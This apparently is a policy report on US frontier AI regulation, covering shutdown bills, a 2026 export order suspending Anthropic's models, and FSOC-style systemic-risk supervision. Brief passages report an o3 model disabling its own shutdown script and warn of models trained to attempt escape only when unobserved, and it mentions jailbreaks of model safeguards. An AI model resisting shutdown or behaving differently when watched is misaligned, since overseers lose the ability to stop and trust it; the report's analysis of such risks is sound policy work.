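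A statute that listed every dangerous test result would soon be out of date, and it might exclude the first serious accident of a new kind. It is better for the statute to set a broad standard and for the regulator to publish examples of evidence that would meet it. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the danger, the department must apply them before making the finding that a final order requires. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, and a provisional order can come before the assessment.

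The trigger also depends on someone noticing the danger. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* welcomes the pressure that mandatory reports would put on developers, but warns that a developer could reduce reports of escapes either by training a model not to try or by accidentally training it to try only when nobody is watching. The two would look the same from outside, but verifiers with access to the company's records and test results would have a better chance of telling them apart than officials who received only the reports.

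### Shutdown systems that nobody has tested

Bureau of AI also argues that a shutdown power is only a "paper control" if nobody can carry out the order, or if nobody has worked out what else would stop working. OpenAI's halt system partly answers this objection by showing that a company can build a fast central control. The GPT-4o rollback shows that a company can also replace a model for ordinary users. Neither is much evidence of how a shutdown would work for a model spread across several clouds, or for a hospital that must change models at short notice.

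The switch must also work on a model that resists it. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The model could edit the script because both were on the same computer. The switch should therefore run on separate equipment that the model can't alter.

The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain shutdown controls, and CISA would publish voluntary standards for using them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could ask a very large developer to demonstrate its controls as part of an assessment. But neither bill expressly requires regular drills. A useful drill would include the cloud hosts and move a few important customers to an older model for an hour. It would cause little disruption compared with a real recall, and any customer that couldn't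 switch would find out before an emergency.

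## The 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models by government order

A month before House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, the Commerce Department used an export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The company switched both off within hours, and they were fully available again less than three weeks later.

### From Mythos to the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company restricted access because the model might also be able to exploit those flaws, according to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*. The White House then intervened in decisions about who could use Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored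 the White House. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an executive order to make the process clearer. He said developers would release models that might create vulnerabilities only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Taken literally, he was describing prior approval, with the burden of proof on the developer.

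The administration soon backed away from the proposal, as the title of Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* indicates. An early draft of the order gave the government 90 days to examine a model, and Trump held the draft back over concerns it would stifle innovation. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, helped persuade him. Sacks dropped his opposition when the review period fell to 30 days.

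On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

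The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) noted that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. The order also covers only cyber dangers, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not by itself qualify a model.

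The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer does not remove the powers that departments already have by law, which another section preserves. The Commerce Department had only a consultative role in the new review, but ten days later it used one of those powers.

### The order of June 12

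In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards against misuse of its hacking skills. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping it test those safeguards before the launch. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, and it monitored use of the model so that it could stop attacks quickly.

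Another company, reportedly Amazon, then found a narrower jailbreak. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent received Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026).

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it saw had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

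At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence "until further notice" to export either model to any country or release it to any foreign person, wherever they were (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). The restriction included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not sort its customers by nationality, it disabled both models for everyone that night and left its other models running.

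The order therefore cut off Americans too, although it was based on a law about foreigners. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials intended this and knew Anthropic could comply only by cutting everyone off. An unnamed official had told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. That goal would require keeping the model from American criminals as well as foreign spies.

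### The return of the models and the limited release of GPT-5.6

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26 that allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He wrote of "significant progress" and said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reported that foreign staff at the approved organisations and at Anthropic could also use the model. The public still could not use Fable 5.

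Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by July 1, when Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

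OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to a government request to limit the release of its own model, GPT-5.6. When it announced the model on June 26, it offered access only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that the administration would approve customers case by case. It attributed the request to concerns in the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

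On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The delay was shorter than Anthropic's and disrupted fewer people, because no customer depended on the model yet. But if OpenAI had objected to the request, it would have had even less to challenge than a company that receives a secret letter, because there was no order to take to court.

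### The framework nobody outside has read

The voluntary review was due on August 1, and an official said the administration had finished it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Large developers had reportedly read it, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026), so companies that had seen the rules could prepare for them before their smaller competitors knew what they were.

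Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the process. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group sued four federal offices on September 1 to enforce the request. The government quickly handed over 132 pages. Gary Marcus (2026), who asked the Senate for an FDA-style review in 2023, reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly all the useful text was redacted.

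The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, including which models the government reviews, who decides and how long a decision takes.

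### What export controls reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export-control system under a 2018 statute. The system covers goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, make or use something else. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

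BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic was the first to restrict access to an AI model.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries. Officials feared that the models might reach such users in China, Russia and elsewhere, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military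 intelligence* (2026). The second provision is an odd basis for the order, which also covered Canadian civilians.

The harder legal problem is whether using a model over the internet is an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. The House had passed a bill in January to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

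The government has two possible responses. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's outputs could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build tools for a cyberattack. The government could also point to distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this.

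Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds neither answer convincing. Lutnick restricted the models, not particular outputs, and did not identify any controlled item that the outputs would help make. The rules also already deal with a case similar to distillation. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version.

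The order's broad effect depended on the weakest part of the government's legal argument. An order covering only the weights would have had a much stronger legal basis, but it would not have affected ordinary customers. It would mainly have stopped some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the model, possibly including people needed to fix the jailbreak.

Export controls would also be a poor way to recall open-weight models. The rules exempt software that its developer has made widely available, so a developer that had already published its weights would have a good defence.

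### The episode judged as a recall

On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order. The questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) cover the standard, the evidence, the warning Anthropic received, and who could restore access and on what criteria. A well-drafted recall statute would settle most of these questions in advance.

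| What a statutory recall would need | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| A published standard | None for deciding when a model was too dangerous |
| Evidence | Anthropic received some verbally |
| A named decision-maker | The Secretary of Commerce signed the order |
| A time limit | None |
| Review | Very limited |
| A route to reinstatement | A licence application or negotiation, without published criteria |

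The order did best at making clear who was responsible for the decision. Lutnick signed it, which made one cabinet member responsible, as the FRONTIER Act would. But Anthropic's customers would still have had trouble knowing whom to persuade. Amazon had gone to Bessent, who was disputing with the National Cyber Director over who should lead the response, and the NSA was supposed to judge models under the executive order.

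At a House hearing in July reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said assessment was the job of another part of the Commerce Department and pointed to CAISI, the testing centre. The State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, because "is informed" letters do not require such a review.

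Anthropic may have had informal warning, if Sacks is right that officials first asked it to act. Its formal notice was a letter that took effect immediately. Lutnick mentioned the risk from foreign military intelligence but, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the concern. The FDA can also halt a drug trial without a hearing, but it must then give its reasons in writing by a deadline.

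Anthropic had few ways to appeal. It could ask the same department for a licence. Export regulations generally allow appeals to the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, but that official is junior to the one who signed this order. The 2018 statute also exempts export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, which leaves mainly claims that an official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer whose employees in Canada could no longer use Fable 5, brought such a claim on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

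The missing time limit mattered less than it might have because the order lasted only 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would probably not have considered such a short order either, but Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and seen the department's evidence. Commerce could have supplied some of what was missing without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control describing the technical features that worry the government, so that every developer would know the threshold.

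### Security measure, unlawful licensing or retaliation

The security concern was real. Anthropic had restricted the first Mythos because of its hacking ability, and Fable 5 was safe to offer to the public only if its safeguards worked. The company that reported the jailbreak was one of Anthropic's main investors and had no obvious interest in harming Anthropic. Mayer Brown criticized the legal theory but found a factual basis for the fear of foreign military use. According to a commentary in Lawfare, export controls on such a model "could be justifiable", though similar controls on chips had failed to stop Chinese developers from catching up.

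The case is weaker for this particular order. Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws is specific and easy to test, and the government has not published a rebuttal. If the claim is true, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep anyone from finding those flaws. The government may have known of something worse than the demonstration Anthropic saw, but outsiders cannot tell.

Critics from different political camps describe the result as licensing without a law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, complained in *What Should Be Done* (June 26, 2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based". The Center for American Progress, on the left, accepts that a president may sometimes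 need to restrict a model and that another administration might have done the same to Anthropic, but it objects to one person holding that power in secret. An administration could, for example, choose one political party as a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other.

The best evidence for this reading is Kessler's answer at the July hearing, when a member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A review is not really voluntary if a company risks losing its product by skipping it. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order to Anthropic, which fits this reading, though it may also have wanted good relations with the government for other reasons.

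However, Anthropic could not have followed that path in June, because officials had not yet designed the review. The company had let the government test Fable 5 before release and still had to withdraw it. With a formal licence, it would at least have known that it had permission to launch.

The suspicion that the order was retaliation comes from an earlier dispute. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government also reportedly had no plans to impose export controls on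 other models with similar abilities.

Allies of the administration deny any connection, and several facts support them. Hegseth did not sign the order, and Bessent, who received Amazon's warning, had a reputation for being more reasonable about Anthropic. The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though by request rather than by order. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had already refused a request, that would explain the difference. Officials also lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, sooner than one would expect if the administration had wanted to cripple the company.

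Of the three readings, licensing without a clear legal basis has the most public evidence, and it is compatible with either of the others. Officials could have been using a power that Congress never clearly gave them whether they were motivated by a sincere security concern or a grudge. To tell which motive they had, outsiders would need to see the risk evaluation that Kessler mentioned and know whether CAISI had run the same tests on GPT-5.5.

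## The Financial Stability Oversight Council and a systemic-risk mandate for AI

Systemic-risk designation applies to a whole company, while approvals, pauses and recalls, including the one the Commerce Department improvised in June, apply to one product at a time.

### How one failure spreads

Systemic risk is the danger that one financial institution's failure will spread to others. Suppose Bank A goes bankrupt owing $10 billion to Bank B, which can expect to get back only $4 billion. Bank B has $5 billion of capital to absorb losses, so losing $6 billion bankrupts it too, even if all its other loans are sound. Depositors at other banks cannot tell which one will fail next and start withdrawing their money. To pay them, the banks sell bonds, which pushes down bond prices and weakens every other bank that owns the same bonds.

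Firms can also fail together without owing each other anything, if they share a weakness. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1 percent chance of a serious breakdown in any year. If the breakdowns are independent, an average of one firm breaks down each year, and ten or more break down in the same year only about once in 13 million years. If all 100 depend on one supplier and break down only when it does, the average is still one breakdown a year, but all 100 firms break down together about once a century and none break down in the other years. A regulator that examined each firm separately would see the same 1 percent risk in both cases.

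The insurer AIG had both problems in 2008. It had promised to cover banks' losses on mortgage securities and could not pay when house prices fell across the country. The government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it, largely because its failure would have hurt many other firms. No agency had the job of watching for such connections across the whole financial system until Congress gave it to FSOC in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform law after the crisis.

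### The council's members and powers

FSOC has ten voting members. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and eight others, including the chair of the Federal Reserve, run federal agencies that supervise banks, credit unions, securities, derivatives, housing finance and consumer lending. The tenth is an independent insurance expert whom the President appoints. Three state regulators and the directors of two Treasury offices serve as nonvoting advisory members.

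One of those offices, the Office of Financial Research, collects data for the council and studies how trouble might spread. It can subpoena financial companies that withhold information. This matters because each regulator normally sees only its own industry's side of a deal.

The council's best-known power is to designate a non-bank financial company for stricter supervision. The council must find that the company's financial distress, or the nature, size or interconnectedness of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members then in office must agree, including the Treasury Secretary, which means seven votes when every seat is filled. The company can ask for a hearing before the final vote and can sue afterwards. The council must review each designation every year.

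The Federal Reserve then supervises the company. It sets requirements for capital, which absorbs losses, and for cash and easily sold assets. The company must also pass stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe recession, and write a "living will" explaining how it could go through bankruptcy without causing other companies to fail. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets get this kind of supervision automatically.

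When many firms share a risky activity, FSOC can only recommend new rules to the agency that regulates it. The agency has 90 days to adopt the recommendation or something similar, or explain in writing why it will not. Even a proposed recommendation can have some effect. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was deadlocked over money market funds, which investors had fled during the crisis. FSOC published draft recommendations that November, and the SEC adopted its own reforms in 2014.

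Finance's nearest equivalent to a pause order is the "grave threat" power. If the Federal Reserve finds that a very large bank or designated company poses a grave threat to financial stability, and two-thirds of the council agree, the Federal Reserve can block mergers, restrict products, attach conditions to the company's activities or end some of them. If those measures would not be enough, it can make the company sell assets. The company normally gets a hearing first. The Federal Reserve has never publicly used this power, so nobody knows how quickly it and the council could agree to do so in a crisis.

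FSOC can also designate financial market utilities, the organisations that transfer payments or settle trades between other firms. It can do so if a disruption to the utility could spread serious problems among financial institutions. In July 2012 the council designated eight, including the main clearing houses for American shares and options. Designated utilities must meet stricter standards for managing risk.

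### Four designations and a court defeat

In 2012 the council published guidance on how it would choose non-bank companies. It would first look at those with at least $50 billion in assets that also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. It would then consider each company's size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily customers could replace its services) to judge how much damage its failure might do. It would also consider the company's leverage, short-term funding and existing supervision to judge how vulnerable it was to failing.

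The council designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It added the insurer Prudential that September and MetLife, the largest American life insurer, in December 2014. Roy Woodall, the council's insurance expert, voted against designating Prudential and MetLife. He thought the scenarios behind the decisions, such as huge numbers of policyholders cashing in their policies at once, did not fit how life insurance works.

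MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned its designation in March 2016 in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. Collyer found three faults in the council's decision. The council had promised in its guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and did not admit the change in approach. It also assumed that other firms would suffer serious losses without properly estimating them. And it refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, including whether the cost could weaken the company.

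The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the case in January 2018. The council had already released GE Capital in June 2016, after the company sold businesses and cut its assets by more than half, and AIG in September 2017. When the council released Prudential in October 2018, no designated non-bank company remained, but the eight utilities kept their designations.

The council has since changed its policy on using the power twice. Its 2019 guidance put recommendations about activities first and made designation a last resort. Before designating a company, the council would estimate how likely the company was to get into distress and whether the benefits of designation exceeded the costs. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen argued that this process could take six years, and in November 2023 the council removed those preconditions. It had still designated no new companies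 when Trump returned to office in January 2025. That December, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's letter introducing the council's annual report gave more weight to economic growth and the harm from excessive regulation, a position closer to the 2019 guidance.

Critics see the four designations as arbitrary decisions by a committee that didn't understand the companies. They also worry that investors will assume the government would never let a designated firm fail, and so lend to it at too low an interest rate. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) rejects a multi-agency committee like FSOC as the model for an AI supervisor because such committees "have proved cumbersome".

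Defenders point to GE Capital, which became smaller and safer while under supervision. General Electric also had business reasons to shrink it, but the prospect of lighter regulation was clearly one attraction. Defenders also argue that the danger outside banking has persisted. The Federal Reserve had to support money market funds again in March 2020, despite the 2014 reforms.

Designation can push a firm to change, but in calm times the council has trouble proving that a healthy company might one day bring down others. The financial market utilities were an easier case because the harm is obvious if the country's main clearing house for shares stops working, and the council does not have to predict how it might go bankrupt. This distinction matters for AI because a developer whose model runs inside thousands of other firms has more in common with a clearing house than with a life insurer.

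### Size, interconnection and substitutability for an AI developer

FSOC could not designate OpenAI or Anthropic today. Under Dodd-Frank, a non-bank company counts as financial only if at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets comes from financial activities, and neither developer transfers payments or settles trades. Congress would have to pass a new law with a test of which developers matter to the whole economy. The three measures of potential damage in FSOC's 2012 guidance are a reasonable starting point for that test.

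*Size* is the easiest to measure and probably the least useful. A bank's assets give a rough idea of how much others could lose. An AI developer's revenue measures what customers pay, which can be very different from the harm they would suffer without the model. A hospital might spend a few thousand dollars a month on a model that checks every prescription, while an advertising agency spends far more on generating images. The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by revenue and AI spending, which suits rules about who can afford an audit. A systemic regulator would need to know how many important tasks depend on the model and how soon people would be harmed if it stopped or malfunctioned.

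*Interconnection* is harder to see in AI than in finance. When one bank lends to another, both record the loan. But a hospital may buy its record-keeping software from a company that rents an AI model from a developer, which rents computers from a cloud firm. The hospital's managers may not know which model they are using, and the developer may not know that a hospital relies on its model. Even a hospital that deliberately buys from two software companies can end up with the same model behind both.

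The FRONTIER Act would make a small start. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the act would create the first federal registry of frontier developers. The registry would be public and cover the larger developers, which would also have to disclose their ultimate owners. The government would then know who makes the models but not who depends on them. To find that out, an AI regulator would need something like the Office of Financial Research, with power to collect data from cloud firms and software suppliers as well as developers.

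*Substitutability* is lower than it first appears. A programmer can often redirect a company's requests from one model to another in an afternoon, but a customer with a serious use has to check that the replacement works, and the replacement's owner needs enough chips to serve everyone who switches at once. Suppose one developer handles 40 percent of all requests and two rivals handle 30 percent each, and each rival can serve a tenth more requests than it normally does. If the largest developer goes down, the rivals can together absorb only 6 percent of the original total, or about 15 percent of the displaced requests. Most customers' backups would therefore fail in such an outage, even though each customer could reasonably have told its regulator that it had one.

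The European Union has already adapted these measures to technology companies that serve banks. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, regulators look at how a large failure at a supplier would affect financial stability, how important its customers are, how much they rely on it and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The regulators can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes, and as a last resort national authorities can make banks stop using one. The law covers only finance, but it shows that a government can designate a supplier because of who depends on it.

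### One faulty model in banks, hospitals and software

Suppose a developer updates a popular model. The new version is faster, partly because it skims long documents, sometimes ignoring the last few pages without telling the user. The model passes the developer's tests because they mostly use short documents. On long documents, its serious error rate has risen from 0.1 percent to 2 percent.

Fifty banks use the model to review payments that their systems have flagged as possible fraud. Together they make a million checks a day, so daily errors rise from 1,000 to 20,000. Some fraudulent payments go through, and some honest customers have their wages frozen. Two hundred hospitals use the same model to summarise 100,000 long patient records a day. About 2,000 summaries now leave out something important, such as a recent change in medication, and doctors catch most but not all of these omissions.

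A software company also uses the model to check its code before release. The model misses a flaw near the end of a long file, and the company sends the faulty program to 3,000 customers, including banks that had deliberately chosen a different AI model. The first two groups fail together because they share a supplier, while the problem reaches these banks through another company, much as Bank A's problem spread to Bank B.

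On Tuesday afternoon, no organisation has much reason to suspect the model. A bank sees more fraud than usual, and a hospital sees a few odd summaries. Banks would report to bank regulators, and hospitals would report to health officials. The developer may be the first to receive complaints from all three groups, but its staff would have to notice the pattern among many unrelated reports.

Once they did, they could restore the old version in about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But restoring it would not remove the faulty program from 3,000 customers' computers. The security company CrowdStrike had this problem in July 2024, when it sent out a bad update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals, banks and airlines. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about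 7,000 flights.

A regulator with a systemic mandate could reduce the damage without knowing in advance what would go wrong. It could require the developer to release each update to only 5 percent of its critical customers for the first day. In the example, the banks would make about 950 extra errors on Tuesday instead of 19,000, and comparing the banks that had the update with those that didn't would make the cause much easier to find. The regulator could also make developers keep an older version running and tell customers before a model changes. These rules would slow urgent security fixes, so the regulator would need to exempt those fixes.

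### What designation catches and what it misses

Prior approval would probably not have stopped the Tuesday update. The model could not build a weapon or escape its developer's control, and it passed the tests. The harm came from how many organisations used the same version at once, which nobody can discover by examining the model alone. The table below compares the two approaches in this case and five others.

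| Situation | Approval of each model | Designation of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fault in a model that thousands of firms use | Likely to miss it | Can require gradual updates and backups |
| A developer runs out of money and turns off its servers | Nothing to review | Can require a plan to keep the service running |
| Several developers depend on the same data centre | Outside the review | Can find the shared weakness and set limits |
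| A small company trains a model that could help make a pathogen | Can refuse release | Likely to overlook a company with few customers |
| A large, well-run developer builds a dangerous model | Can refuse release | Needs a separate power to stop it |
| Thousands of firms run their own copies of an open-weight model | One chance, before release | Little effect on the copies |

Financial experience helps most with the second row. A developer's version of a living will might name a cloud firm to keep the model running for 90 days, set aside money to pay for it, and let customers' engineers test the arrangement. The regulator would also have to decide who may hold the weights in the meantime, since a bankrupt company's creditors would probably want to sell them to the highest bidder.

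Designation would do little about a small company with a very dangerous model, which could cause harm even if the company had no customers depending on it. Many supporters of an AI safety board worry most about this case, so a systemic-risk mandate could not replace the power to stop a release. A board could have both, much as Dodd-Frank combines ordinary supervision with the grave-threat power.

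The two approaches also conflict over how many developers there should be. With about five frontier developers, an approval agency can get to know each one well. But the fewer there are, the more customers share each model and the harder it is to replace one that fails. Expensive rules for designated firms could make this worse by keeping newcomers small, or by leading customers to see a designated developer as the safe choice. A regulator could counter this by encouraging hospitals and banks to keep a second supplier, at some extra cost to them.

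After *MetLife*, a board that promised to estimate the likelihood of a failure before designating a developer would have to do so, and it would have very little history to base the estimate on. A test like the one for financial utilities would be easier to defend. Under it, the board would have to show who depends on a developer and what would happen to them during an outage, which it could learn from surveys and drills.

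### What FSOC and Congress have done about AI in finance

FSOC has so far dealt with AI only as a risk within finance. It first called AI an emerging vulnerability in its December 2023 annual report. The council worried about models that nobody can explain, biased or inaccurate results, cyberattacks and dependence on a few outside suppliers. It held a conference on AI with the Brookings Institution in June 2024 and discussed AI again in that year's report. In December 2025 it announced an AI working group to look for ways AI could make the financial system more resilient and to watch for dangers.

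None of this required a developer or a bank to do anything. The council could go further under its existing powers, for example by recommending that bank regulators make every large bank report which AI models its critical services depend on. A 1962 law already lets those regulators examine some companies that provide services to banks. The federal regulator of credit unions lost a similar power more than twenty years ago, and FSOC has repeatedly asked Congress to restore it.

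Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC under President Biden, warned that many firms might build on the same few models and so make the same mistake at once. In 2023 the SEC, acting on its own, proposed rules for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive software, but the rules dealt mainly with conflicts of interest, and the agency withdrew them in June 2025.

Some senators wanted FSOC to do more than publish warnings. *AI Financial Risk, Rules*, a short analysis by the financial-policy consultancy FedFin, describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would make the council quickly study AI's risks to financial stability and report to Congress. The council and the agencies would then have to act on the conclusions, including through designation. The bill would also give the SEC more authority over predictive software, and FedFin expected it to lead to new stress tests involving AI. The description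 closely matches the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Senators Mark Warner of Virginia and John Kennedy of Louisiana introduced in December 2023. Seven months earlier, Kennedy had asked Altman and Marcus what reforms they would propose.

That bill did not pass before its Congress ended. Under such a bill, the Council could designate an investment firm that traded with AI, but not the developer of the firm's model unless Congress also changed the definition of a financial company. Other members of Congress have worried more about too much regulation. In 2025 Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Representative French Hill of Arkansas introduced a bill to let financial firms test AI products under relaxed rules.

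### Examiners inside the companies

A designation would have little effect without people to enforce it. Each of the largest American banks has its own team of federal examiners, who work on it all year. They read internal reports, question managers and follow up on old problems. When they find a weakness, they can tell the bank to fix it long before anyone goes to court. Most findings stay confidential, partly so that a warning doesn't start a run on the bank.

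Thomas thinks enforcement of AI rules should work mainly this way. Examiners would look at how a developer chooses data, trains its models and monitors them after release. They would be separate from the technical staff who design the tests. Most disputes would end in an agreement to fix the problem, and the rare cases that could not be settled would go to formal hearings.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, published a plan for resident AI examiners on November 17, according to Targeted News Service. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing a federal team inside each company that develops the most advanced models. Kelly takes the idea from the supervision of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants, and he also mentions the Pentagon, which stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being built.

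Kelly's examiners would have full access to a company's facilities, and to its models while they were still being developed. They would check that the safeguards matched a new hazard scale, which would work like the safety levels for laboratories that handle germs. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to write it. Examiners would stay out of content moderation and business decisions.

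The plan is vaguer about what happens when an examiner finds a problem. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* does not name the agency that would employ the examiners or explicitly give them the power to halt a model. Its most specific penalties are for companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work and knowingly hide serious risks. It is less clear what would happen to a developer with no such contracts if it ignored the examiners' advice.

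*The Frontier Scenario*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a fictional company, Unicorn AI, in its first year under the group's proposed rules. Unicorn is the twelfth company to cross the legal thresholds for computing power and spending. The law automatically treats it as systemically important, as Dodd-Frank does with the largest banks, so no council has to vote. A team of 10 to 12 examiners is stationed at the company and can read test results, risk assessments and records of which warnings staff passed to their managers. The examiners don't approve research or sit in on product decisions.

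Because the examiners know the company well, they notice when a safety test that used to take six weeks suddenly takes two, and they ask why. Every quarter the company also reports how much of its research is done by AI systems and how much of that work a person checks. The examiners make their own estimates, and a large gap between the two would suggest that one is wrong.

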